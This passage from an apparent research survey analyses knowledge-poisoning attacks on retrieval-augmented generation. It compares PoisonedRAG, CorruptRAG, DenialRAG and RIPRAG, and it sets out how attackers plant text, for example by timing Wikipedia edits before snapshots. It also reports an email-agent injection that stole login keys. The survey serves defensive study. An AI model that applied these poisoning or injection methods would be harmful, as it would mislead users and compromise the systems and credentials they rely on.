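When users paraphrased the target question, retrieval fell by less than ten points on most collections, and the attacker could recover the loss by fitting the prefix to several paraphrases at once. Moving the prefix had a larger effect with one model, OpenAI's embeddings, where a prefix made for the start of the document stopped working almost entirely when Chang and colleagues moved it 20 tokens further in. A system that adds a title or header to each passage could accidentally cause such a shift and defeat the attack, unless the attacker anticipates it.

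### From retrieval to harmful actions

Chang and colleagues also tested whether language models followed the planted instruction. In a question-answering test, open models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families followed the instruction to answer "Yes" between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and collection. The average over all combinations was about 65%, even though retrieval was nearly perfect on most collections.

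One of their demonstrations used agents that search a user's email. They took one user's messages from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, and had a language model write ten questions that this user might ask. For each question, they planted one malicious email. They tested a system of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In 80% of trials, the planted email caused the agents to run a program that stole the user's login keys.

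It is less clear how much the optimised prefix contributed to this result. The 80% came from an email that contained both the prefix and the user's question. An email that only repeated the question before the instruction succeeded in 56% of trials. Both emails reached the top five every time, so the 24-point difference must have arisen after retrieval. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the order was reversed: the combined email succeeded in 36% of trials and the repeated question in 56%. The test used only ten questions, so neither difference is strong evidence about the prefix.

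The optimised prefix did help in one of the five email tasks, in which the planted text was meant to spread itself through further emails. In that task, repeating the question got the email into the top five results for only 56% of searches with GPT-4o, because the agent often rewrote the question before searching, whereas the optimised prefix got it there every time.

A single agent built on GPT-4o ran the planted program in at most 4% of trials, although retrieval was again perfect. Chang and colleagues suggest that the multi-agent system is more vulnerable because the agent that runs programs receives neither the email nor the user's question, and trusts the agent that passes it the code. The 4% and 80% figures come from the same model with nearly the same retrieval, so system design matters far more here than access to the retriever.

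### Transfer to an unknown retriever

An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses might prepare a passage with another model and hope it still works. This almost never succeeds when the attacker also doesn't know the question. Zhong and colleagues found exposure below 0.5% when they transferred passages between similar retrievers, and none between different families. In the 2025 reproduction, most combinations of seven retrievers gave 0.0%. In the 2026 tests, every combination of eight retrievers stayed below 1%, including those targeting Contriever. POISONCRAFT's passages did slightly better, but only within the top fifty.

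Transfer works much better when the attacker knows the question. Chang and colleagues prepared prefixes with each of their eight models and tested them on the other seven. On average across the 56 combinations, the planted document reached the top five for about 61% of the FiQA questions. Prefixes made with OpenAI's model worked on the other models about 71% of the time, but prefixes made with the other models worked on OpenAI's only 20% of the time. The individual figures are rough, because every published rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each is based on about ten questions.

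The difference between 1% and 61% probably comes from what the planted text contains. A prefix made for one question can use words related to its subject, which any reasonable retriever will match to the question. A passage made for thousands of unrelated questions has no common subject to draw on, so it has to exploit peculiarities of one model. The MIRAGE results are consistent with this explanation. Its planted documents are readable and about the right fact, and they reached the top five in most fact-level trials even though the surrogate differed from the target's retriever. FiQA is also much smaller than the collections in the other transfer tests, which makes it easier to reach the top five.

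None of these transfer tests covers an attacker who first trains a surrogate to imitate the target. Li and colleagues left this attack out of the 2026 tests because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and training good imitations of several large retrievers would be expensive. They note that the attack could come closer to the white-box results than direct transfer does.

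### Whether parameters help when the question is known

PoisonedRAG is the best test of how much knowledge of the retriever helps an attacker, because researchers have run its black-box and white-box versions under the same conditions. The black-box version copies the question into the poisoned passage, while the white-box version uses the retriever's gradients to tune the text.

| Test | White-box ASR | Black-box ASR |
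|---|---|---|
| Original paper, Natural Questions, five passages | 97% | 97% |
| Original paper, HotpotQA, five passages | 94% | 99% |
| Original paper, MS-MARCO, five passages | 90% | 91% |
| RAG Security Bench, Natural Questions | 64% | 62% |
| CorruptRAG paper, MS-MARCO, one passage, human scoring | 58% | 73% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters gave the attacker no clear advantage in any of these tests. The two-point lead in RAG Security Bench is well within the sampling error for 100 questions. In the CorruptRAG paper, the white-box version was 15 points worse.

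A passage containing a copy of the question already scores close to the maximum, so gradient-based tuning can raise its score only slightly. When almost all the retrieved passages are already poisoned, one more is unlikely to change the generator's answer. Tuning can also make the text less readable. Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) suggest in the *RIPRAG* preprint that grammatical errors and incoherence make a generator less likely to base its answer on a passage, which would explain why the white-box version sometimes does worse.

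Access through an embedding interface gave a similar result. Chang and colleagues compared their prefix with a copy of the question on Natural Questions, using one false passage and Llama-2-7B as the generator. Both attacks succeeded 58% of the time, but the prefix used only two tokens, which may make the passage harder to detect.

Knowledge of the question and access to the retriever are therefore largely substitutes. An attacker who has the exact question usually doesn't need access to the retriever if the planted text is a false statement on the same subject. Access becomes valuable when the attacker lacks the question, as in POISONCRAFT, or wants to plant something unrelated to it, as in Chang and colleagues' attack. A white-box label is a poor reason to dismiss a PoisonedRAG result as unrealistic, since the attack works about as well without access.

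### Learning from the system's answers

RIPRAG's attacker learns from the target system's answers. A small language model writes a false document for a target question. The attacker adds the document to the corpus and asks the question, and the system's answer shows whether the attempt worked. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to write more documents like the successful ones. Because most early attempts fail, the small model also receives a partial reward for documents that resemble the question and contain the target answer. The attacker can calculate this partial reward without the target system.

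Xi and colleagues tested the attack on a system that combines two embedding models and reorders their results with a reranker. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions with one planted document per question. Under "PoisonedRAG, surrogate", the attacker tunes the text on Contriever, which this system doesn't use. Under "Simple feedback", a language model revises the document using the results of its earlier attempts, without any training.

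| Generator | PoisonedRAG, black-box | PoisonedRAG, surrogate | Simple feedback | RIPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 29% | 22% | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 21% | 46% | 76% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 39% | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp | 23% | 17% | not tested | 52% |

On this system, PoisonedRAG did worse with the wrong surrogate than with no surrogate, where it only copies the question. This was true in all four rows, and in ten of the 12 combinations of generator and dataset that Xi and colleagues tested.

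Feedback helped in every case, but the gain varied. RIPRAG was only eight points ahead of simple feedback with InternLM2.5-7B and 58 points ahead with GLM4-9B. With GLM4-9B, it also did better on this system than on a simpler one with Contriever and a reranker, where its ASR was 72%. A more complicated system should not be easier to attack, so some of the variation probably comes from the training process rather than the systems.

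Lv and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from the target's answers by training the model with the partial reward alone, which does not use those answers. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and three planted documents per question, the ASR fell from 72% to 48% on Natural Questions, from 82% to 76% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 20% on MS-MARCO. The model trained this way scored within about four points of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and much lower on MS-MARCO.

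The one-document budget leaves out the access needed for training. According to Lv and colleagues, training typically takes "hundreds to thousands of query-injection cycles", each of which requires at least one new document in the corpus and one query to the system. A run of 1,000 cycles therefore involves at least 1,000 writes and 1,000 queries, even if only one document per target question remains at the end. The estimate seems to apply to a whole training run, so an attacker with 100 target questions could average about ten writes per question. PoisonedRAG's attacker needs five writes per question and doesn't have to query the system at all.

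These attempts all take place on the target system, where the operator can limit or notice them, unlike requests to an embedding provider. Lv and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The attack also depends on how soon new documents become searchable. If a corpus updates once a day and each attempt has to wait for the result of the last, 500 cycles would take more than 16 months.

The planted documents can reveal the attack to a human reader. In an example from the preprint, the text begins with a statement that it should make a particular question yield the answer "Penelope Lively". The model had learned to write instructions to the generator because training rewarded it only for deceiving the system, not for avoiding human notice.

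## Getting text into the corpus and keeping it there

RIPRAG's attacker adds hundreds of documents to the target corpus during training, and PoisonedRAG's attacker adds five for each question. In experiments, researchers usually insert the poisoned passages directly into their own copy of the corpus. *ToxicRAG* explicitly does not address whether any real system would give an attacker such access.

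### Routes into a corpus

Zou and colleagues name three routes into the corpus: malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news or websites that the attacker runs, and an insider who adds text to a company's private database. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues add Reddit. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who can edit one public paragraph, create one page that a search engine indexes, or change one entry in an internal knowledge base. Chang and colleagues showed with planted messages that email is another route, because an outsider can add text to a searchable mailbox by writing to its owner.

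| Route | Who can use it | Who reviews the text | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a public wiki | Almost anyone | Other editors, mostly after publication | An editor reverts it, often within minutes |
| Attacker's own website | Anyone who pays for a domain | Nobody before publication, but a search engine decides whether to index and rank it | The attacker stops paying, or the search engine drops the page |
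| Forum post or public profile | Anyone with an account | The platform's moderators, mostly after publication | A moderator deletes it |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A spam filter | The recipient deletes it |
| Shared company documents | Staff and others with editing rights | Depends on the company | A colleague notices the error or replaces the document |

Almost anyone can edit a public wiki, but many people check the edits. Attackers can keep a false page on their own website for years, but they still need a search engine to find it and rank it highly. Most outsiders can't add to a company's documents, but an insider can do so with genuine credentials. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which checking where documents came from gave no protection against an insider with valid signing credentials.

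An attacker can also buy a website that people already trust. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads their own copy of the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets. A retrieval system that regularly downloads a fixed list of sites would have the same weakness, since it would index whatever a new owner put there. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for such purchases and found no evidence of an attack.

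### The RAG Paradox

Many systems display their sources so that users can check the answers. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that this also shows attackers where to post false documents. An attacker can ask the system a question, see that the answer relied on LinkedIn or Reddit, and publish there. The attacker can also read the retrieved documents and imitate their wording.

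Choi and colleagues first published a profile of an invented person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity used the profile in their answers. They then chose questions that both systems answered correctly from retrieved documents, published false documents about those questions, and asked them again. The table shows how often each system cited a false document and how its accuracy changed.

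| Subject | ChatGPT cited it | ChatGPT accuracy | Perplexity cited it | Perplexity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | 75% | 100% → 40% | 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 100% → 75% | 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 100% → 90% | 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Product reviews | 10% | 100% → 90% | 70% | 100% → 30% |

These tests are valuable because the false text had to get through publication, indexing and ranking on the real web. But the samples are small. There were ten everyday questions and ten about products, so ChatGPT's 10% on each set is a single question. The fictional people are also easy targets because nobody else has written about them. Perplexity's results on product reviews are the most worrying, because the attack removed the correct answer from seven of the ten responses even though other text on these subjects exists.

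Displayed sources show an attacker where to write and what wording to imitate. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues ran their attack on their own system with and without the analysis of retrieved documents, using three datasets and four retrievers. The analysis raised the success rate by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Imitating the wording therefore helps little, and most of the benefit must come from knowing where to write. That benefit is limited for popular subjects, because an attacker could guess that a system uses Wikipedia and Reddit. It is probably greater for specialised subjects, where a system may depend on a handful of sites that an outsider would not think of.

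Hiding the sources would deprive attackers of this information, but it would also prevent users from noticing that an answer rests on a dubious page. Partly because users can notice this when sources are shown, Choi and colleagues designed their documents to look natural. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the naturalness of their documents for medical questions at 4.91 on average, compared with 2.83 for PoisonedRAG's, which open by repeating the question. Natural text is also more likely to escape a moderator's attention.

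### How Carlini and colleagues reached 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. This is the usual evidence that attackers can write to Wikipedia, but it concerns training data. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling the live site and instead publishes regular full snapshots, which developers download to train language models. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. An attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article can edit it just beforehand, and the false text stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

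The first step is to predict the copying time. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, and the whole process took nearly a day. The start time was public and the speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. If the current snapshot starts at $t_0$, and the previous one started at $t_{0,\mathrm{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\mathrm{prev}}$, the predicted time for article $i$ is

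$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}}).$$

Wikipedia does not publish $t_{i,\mathrm{prev}}$, the time at which article $i$ was copied for the previous snapshot, but its edit histories reveal it approximately. The copy was made after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that is missing from it. For a rarely edited article, these two edits may be days apart. Because each program copies its articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range, and a straight line fitted through the ranges gives an estimate for every article. The average error of this estimate was at most 27 minutes, and predicting the next snapshot from it added up to about 30 minutes in most cases. An attacker could therefore usually time an edit to within an hour of the copy.

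The second step is to find out how long a malicious edit survives. Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia, so they examined all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by typical phrases in the editors' comments and assumed that each undid the edit immediately before it. Half of the reversions happened within about five minutes, but roughly 35% took more than 30 minutes, 32% more than an hour and 10% more than a day.

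This method probably underestimates how long false text survives. If the vandalism came from an edit before the last one, the measured time is too short. More importantly, the distribution excludes edits that nobody ever reverts, and a plausible falsehood in a neglected article may never be reverted.

The last step combines the two. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives editors time to revert the change. If the attacker shifts every edit by the same amount $a$ from the predicted time, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

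$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\Big(1-p_{\mathrm{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\mathrm{high}})\Big)\Big(1-\mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\mathrm{low}}\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of articles, $t_i^{\mathrm{low}}$ and $t_i^{\mathrm{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which Wikipedia could have copied article $i$, and $p_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the change before the later of these times. The best value of $a$ gives 6.5%. This is far below the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, because the formula counts an edit only if it came before the earliest possible copying time, and then requires it to survive until the latest.

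Carlini and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so nobody could really poison 6.5% of it. They also chose $a$ with hindsight, which raises the estimate further. But they counted only one attempt per article, which lowers it. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English, with rates from 0.95% to 25.3% across the languages they tested. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

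### What the estimate means for a retrieval corpus

Zou and colleagues cite the 6.5% estimate from Carlini and colleagues and conclude that editing a few Wikipedia articles would be enough to carry out PoisonedRAG. Zhang and colleagues cite the same study as a demonstration that people can manipulate Wikipedia in practice. The study is weaker support than these citations suggest, because Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves and estimated everything from past ones.

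Whether a 6.5% survival rate is enough also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker poisoning training data can edit many articles and doesn't care which edits survive. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier attacks often needed only 0.01% of the data, so 6.5% is ample. An attacker poisoning the answer to one question needs a particular passage to survive. A single well-timed edit has an average survival chance of 6.5%, and five separate edits would leave an average of only about 0.33 passages in the snapshot.

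The attacker has some choice over where to put a false passage, because a retriever typically scores passages rather than whole articles. A false passage about OpenAI could go in an obscure article that few editors watch, where its chance of survival may be well above average. But black-box PoisonedRAG's passages begin with a user's question, which would look strange in an encyclopaedia. The reversion times come from edits of all kinds, so they don't show how long such a passage would last.

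The estimate applies best to a system whose corpus is a Wikipedia snapshot, like the one behind Natural Questions. The attacker would have to get the false text into the particular snapshot that the operator downloads, but the text would then stay in the corpus until the operator replaced it. The 6.5% has no clear meaning for a system that searches the live site, because there is no snapshot to anticipate. The attack then depends on how long the text stays online and whether anyone asks the target question in that time.

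The operator of a system based on snapshots can also hold each new snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime, a defence that Carlini and colleagues suggested to Wikipedia. By their figures, this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, but the corpus would always be at least a day old.

### Exposure windows

In a system that keeps updating its corpus, poisoned text can affect answers only for a limited time. The attacker publishes the text, a crawler copies it, and the system adds the copy to its index, where the retriever can find it. An editor or moderator may later delete the original, but the system keeps its copy until the crawler returns or the operator removes it. The attack therefore works only if the crawler copies the text before it is deleted and a user asks the target question while the copy is still in the index.

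A simple calculation shows the effect of the crawler's schedule. Suppose the text stays online for a time $L$, the crawler visits at intervals of $C$, and $L$ is shorter than $C$. If the attacker publishes at a random moment, the crawler finds the text with probability $L/C$, and the system then keeps it for a time $C$. The expected exposure is

$$\frac{L}{C}\times C = L,$$

so on average the text is searchable for exactly as long as it was online, however often the crawler visits. But the outcomes are very uneven. With a daily crawl, an edit that survives for five minutes has a chance of one in 288 of entering the index, and if it does, it stays there for a day. An attacker who can predict the crawl gets the whole day every time.

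If users ask the target question only occasionally, for example ten times a day, a false sentence that stays searchable for five minutes would be there for an average of 0.03 questions. The same sentence in an index that the operator rebuilds once a month would be there for 300. Time therefore constrains an attacker who writes to a closely watched live source much more than one who gets text into a snapshot or owns the website.

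### Measuring exposure in a live database

Xu and colleagues examine a system that makes new documents searchable before it has finished checking them, because its users want fresh information. They distinguish two periods. Unvetted exposure, $E_u$, is the time during which users can retrieve a document that nobody has verified. Poisoning exposure, $E_p$, is the time during which users can retrieve a malicious document, whether or not it has passed verification. Their protocol gives every new document a deadline $T_p$. If the check has not finished by then, the system hides the document, so that

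$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\mathrm{hide}},$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{hide}}$ is the time the system needs to stop returning it. A separate program enforces the deadline, so a queue of unchecked documents cannot delay it.

They tested the protocol on 600 posts from old internet discussion groups, to which they added six poisoned texts, each repeating a question. In each of five versions of the test, the system answered eight questions they had written the poison for, eight others on the same topic and eight on unrelated topics. They also ran the same tests on artificial data, with numerical vectors in place of texts.

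Across the two kinds of data, the poison reached the top five results for 75% to 100% of the questions it was written for, 12% to 38% of the other questions on the same topic, and none of the 40 unrelated questions. The same-topic figures are imprecise because they represent only one to three questions out of eight, and zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The results still agree with the earlier evidence that an attacker who knows only the topic can reach some of the questions about it, but far fewer than one who knows the question itself.

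The deadline made a difference only when the verifier fell behind. When the verifier was several seconds behind, users retrieved poisoned text a median of 49 times with no checking, 34 times with checking but no deadline, and seven times with a one-second deadline. A two-second deadline raised the median from seven to 14. When the verifier kept up, there were three poisoned retrievals with or without a deadline.

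When Xu and colleagues checked every document before anyone could retrieve it, poisoned retrievals fell to zero. With a slow verifier, however, clean documents took 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with three milliseconds under the deadline protocol. Under that protocol, all six of the clean documents they tracked disappeared again before the verifier reached them, typically for about five seconds. A six-second delay would hardly matter for most uses, so checking first would be the better choice for them. The deadline is more attractive when verification takes hours, as it might if people had to do it, but the study tested only delays of seconds.

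A deadline limits how long unchecked text is visible, but poisoned text that passes the check stays visible until somebody finds it. Xu and colleagues built a detector for one type of poison. It caught 125 of 128 texts of that type, but only 4 of 64 after they added a natural-sounding ending. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean texts. In their simulation, every poisoned text that the detector approved was still searchable when the test ended. How long poison lasts therefore depends mainly on whether anyone recognises it, and the protocol cannot help them do so.

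An operator who discovers poison must still remove it, and may know only that one source or batch of documents is suspect. In one test, removing everything from the source eliminated all the poison but had a collateral removal rate of about 83%. Removing only the batch lowered that rate to 43%, and identifying the exact items lowered it to zero. A hidden document may also survive in backups, so restoring a backup could bring the poison back unless a record of the removal remains.

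### Why a few passages can be enough

PoisonedRAG's five passages are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus, but they compete for retrieval only with the few others on the same subject. Adding a million passages on unrelated subjects would barely affect them. The share of the corpus is therefore a poor measure of the poison budget when the attacker knows the question. It is more useful for attacks like POISONCRAFT, which had to spread its passages over many subjects and needed 0.5% of the corpus.

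An attack that adds only one passage per question can still poison a large share of a small corpus. In the ToxicRAG experiments on Natural Questions, the corpus held only 115 to 127 clean passages, and the attacker added 100 poisoned ones, one for each target question, so nearly half of the resulting corpus was poisoned.

An attack is harder to carry out with more passages, because each one has to get past reviewers and survive until the crawler arrives, and several similar passages are easier to notice than one. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore limit every attack to one passage per question. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's single black-box passage still reached the top five for 99% of the questions, so the limit barely affected exposure. But the generator also received four other passages, and with GPT-3.5 the attack succeeded for only 54% of the questions. The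 original PoisonedRAG paper reported 92% with GPT-3.5 and five passages.

The papers' results are only roughly comparable. With GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues found that one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded for 69% of the questions, while RAG Security Bench reported 62% for the full attack. Adding poisoned passages should not make an attack weaker, so differences in the questions, prompts and scoring must account for at least some of the gap.

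### Single-passage attacks at equal budgets

An attacker with one passage can't outnumber the legitimate ones, so has to get the generator to disregard them. CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated. DenialRAG names the correct answer and gives a supposed reason why earlier sources were wrong. ToxicRAG invents events that made the old answer obsolete and organisations that endorse the new one. All three attacks therefore need the correct answer as well as the question, although ToxicRAG gets the answer from a language model.

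Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks that each used one passage. AuthChain supports the false answer with invented expert sources. The table shows success rates, measured by substring matching, on 100 Natural Questions items for eight generators.

| Generator | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | Prompt injection | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 77% | 50% | 87% | 68% |
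| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 66% | 84% | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% | 86% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 83% | 84% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 41% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 82% | 92% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 76% | 54% | 38% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 60% | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Average | 71% | 71% | 66% | 63% | 51% |

DenialRAG and CorruptRAG-AK do equally well on average, but DenialRAG works best on the small open models, while CorruptRAG-AK is far ahead on GPT-5.5. Newer models are not reliably safer, since every attack did better against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o. An attacker who doesn't know the generator and has only one passage can't be sure which attack to choose.

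To find out why DenialRAG works, Zhurekbay and colleagues removed parts of its passage and tested the rest on four of the generators. On Natural Questions, the average success rate fell from 79% to 59% without the denial of the correct answer, but only to 76% when a one-sentence denial replaced the full explanation. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore comes from contradicting the correct answer, and the full explanation adds little. On MS-MARCO, the full explanation raised the success rate by about seven points over the one-sentence denial.

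Even with equal budgets, the same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded for 85% of Natural Questions items with GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' tests but for only 44% in the table above, a larger gap than most of those between attacks in the table. Zhurekbay and colleagues used only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which excludes the easiest targets. They also scored answers by substring matching, whereas Zhang and colleagues' figures appear to come from an LLM judge. However, in the CorruptRAG paper's comparison, the choice of scoring method changed the result for CorruptRAG-AK by only three points.

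A single poisoned passage can nevertheless succeed when it is retrieved alongside many others. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from five to 30, CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same. But an attack that relies on one passage fails if an editor removes it before the crawler arrives, whereas an attacker who planted five could lose one and still mislead the generator with the other four.

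## The document collections used in tests

Giving a generator 30 passages makes it harder to mislead only if some of the passages beside the poisoned one contain the correct answer. Few of these passages contain it in the collections that researchers normally use.

### Few correct passages in the top five

For RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an attack and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the five retrieved passages supported the correct answer. For most Natural Questions items, only one did. The other four didn't answer the question, so a poisoned passage, which repeats the question, could easily outrank them.

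The corpus for Natural Questions comes from Wikipedia, which normally states a fact in one or two articles, whereas thousands of pages on the open web may state it. The benchmark's SQuAD corpus probably repeats facts even less often. Zhang and colleagues built it by adding about 21,000 passages from SQuAD to the 5.2 million passages of HotpotQA, so a typical question has little relevant text beyond the passage it was written about. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 91% of questions on this corpus, its highest rate on the five datasets.

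Retrieving more passages does little to stop attacks in such a corpus. On Natural Questions, most attacks remained highly effective regardless of how many passages the system retrieved, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

### Results on the expanded corpora

Zhang and colleagues built expanded corpora to test what happens when correct text is plentiful. The medium version has five extra correct passages for each of the 100 target questions, and the large version has 30. On Natural Questions, this adds 500 or 3,000 passages, 0.02% or 0.11% of the corpus. The table gives the ASR of two attacks.

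| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, original | Medium | Large | CorruptRAG-AK, original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

PoisonedRAG here refers to the black-box version. On Natural Questions, no attack except CorruptRAG-AK had a success rate above 16% on the medium corpus or 10% on the large one. Black-box prompt injection fell from 94% on the original corpus to 16% on the medium one and 8% on the large one. Success rates fell even more for attacks that make the system refuse to answer. The most effective of the three that target particular questions fell from 87% to 5% on the medium corpus and 4% on the large one.

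The trigger attack Phantom had also failed on the original corpus, but Zhang and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's use of cosine similarity. With the dot product, Phantom's attack success rate was 97% on the original corpus but still 0% on both expanded corpora.

The ASR makes the protection look better than it was, because five correct passages per question often kept the attacker's answer from appearing but much less often led to a correct answer. On the medium MS-MARCO corpus, the system answered 97% of the target questions correctly without an attack and 34% under PoisonedRAG. The attacker's answer appeared for only 30% of the questions, so at least 36% received neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. On the medium Natural Questions corpus, accuracy fell from 98% to 65% although the ASR was 11%.

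### Passages displaced and passages disbelieved

Extra correct text can stop an attack by displacing poisoned passages from the top five or by leading the generator to disregard those that remain. Retrieval F1 helps to separate these two effects. Some attacks have an F1 of 1.00, which implies five planted passages per question, so F1 is again the average share of the top five that is poisoned.

If that share is $F$, exposure must lie between $F$ and $5F$. It equals $F$ if the poisoned passages fill all five places for some questions and none for the others, and $5F$ if they are spread out one per question. Exposure also can't exceed 100%. Dividing the ASR by these limits gives a range for the success rate once a poisoned passage has reached the generator:

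$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{\min(1,\,5F)} \;\le\; P(A \mid E) \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\,\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{F}\right).$$

The lower limit assumes that the system never gives the target answer without exposure, which is reasonable here because of how the benchmark selects its questions. Applied to the published figures for Natural Questions, the formula gives these ranges:

| Attack and corpus | Share of places | Exposure | ASR | Success once exposed |
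|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original | 96% | 96–100% | 62% | 62–65% |
| PoisonedRAG, medium | 48% | 48–100% | 11% | 11–23% |
| PoisonedRAG, large | 19% | 19–95% | 3% | 3–16% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, original | 86% | 86–100% | 89% | 89–100% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, medium | 7% | 7–35% | 14% | 40–100% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, original | 95% | 95–100% | 88% | 88–93% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, medium | 40% | 40–100% | 50% | 50–100% |
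| CorruptRAG-AK, large | 17% | 17–85% | 20% | 24–100% |

PoisonedRAG failed mainly because its passages, once retrieved, mostly no longer changed the generator's answer. On the medium corpus they still made up almost half of the retrieved passages, but they succeeded for at most 23% of the questions for which they were retrieved. CorruptRAG-AS failed mainly because its passages were seldom retrieved. They were retrieved for at most 35% of the questions, and on the large corpus they almost never appeared in the top five. CorruptRAG-AK, which states the same claim in ordinary prose, had fewer passages retrieved than PoisonedRAG on the medium corpus but succeeded more than four times as often. An attack can therefore succeed even when several correct passages are retrieved if its text gives a reason to reject the correct answer, but not if it relies on outnumbering the correct passages.

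Displacement also depends on the retriever. When Contriever-ms replaced Contriever, the attack success rate (ASR) of CorruptRAG-AS on the medium corpus rose from 15% to 66%, because its passages now filled 54% of the retrieval slots. PoisonedRAG's ASR rose only from 12% to 18%.

### How the benchmark's correct passages were made

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the additional passages supporting the correct answer, then put the target question at the start of each one. Black-box PoisonedRAG also puts the target question at the start of its passages to get them retrieved. Zhang and colleagues' test therefore assumes that the defender knows the exact wording of the question, which is as strong an assumption as it is for an attacker.

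A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the retriever can't distinguish between the attacker's $b$ passages and $h$ correct passages that also begin with the question. The attacker's expected share of the top five is then

$$\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

With five poisoned passages, the formula gives a share of 50% on the medium corpus and 14% on the large one. PoisonedRAG's actual share, averaged over the five datasets, was 50% on the medium corpus and 20% on the large one, so counting the two kinds of passages comes close to predicting the fall in retrieval. By the same formula, an attacker would need to plant 30 passages, six times as many, to regain half of the places on the large corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not test more than five.

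Natural text would probably protect the system less. It rarely repeats the question, so poisoned passages that do would still tend to rank above it. The invented passages also state the correct answer plainly and agree with each other, whereas real documents may be out of date or mention the answer only in passing. Even without an attack, adding the invented passages raised accuracy on the Natural Questions targets from 82% to 98%. The expanded corpora therefore favour the defender. They most resemble collections that do repeat users' questions, such as help pages with lists of frequently asked questions.

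The repeated questions may also explain why TrustRAG, the defence that filters out suspicious passages, performed poorly on the large Natural Questions corpus. It discarded between 91% and 100% of the genuine passages, depending on the attack. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often removed all five retrieved passages even when every one was genuine. TrustRAG groups similar passages and looks for poison among them, and passages that all begin with the same question are bound to look similar. A corpus with many versions of the same correct statement can therefore cause a defence that treats similarity as a sign of attack to discard genuine passages.

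### Widely covered, obscure and new facts

The original and expanded corpora suggest that the risk is higher for facts that few passages cover, although neither was built to test this. A question about the capital of France resembles the expanded case, because almost any large collection has many passages with the answer and the generator learned it in training. A question about a small charity's director may have one relevant page or none, so an attacker who writes about the charity has hardly any competition for the top five results.

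New facts are vulnerable in the same way at first. In the first hours after a company announces a merger, the collection may hold only a few reports of it, and the generator's training data contains nothing about it. The high success rates on benchmarks with one correct passage per question are more relevant to these cases than to famous facts.

In a small live test by Choi and colleagues, questions about invented people were easier targets than everyday questions. This gives some support to the idea that facts are easier to attack when fewer documents state them. A proper test would use natural wording and the same attack to compare real facts that differ in how many independent documents state them.

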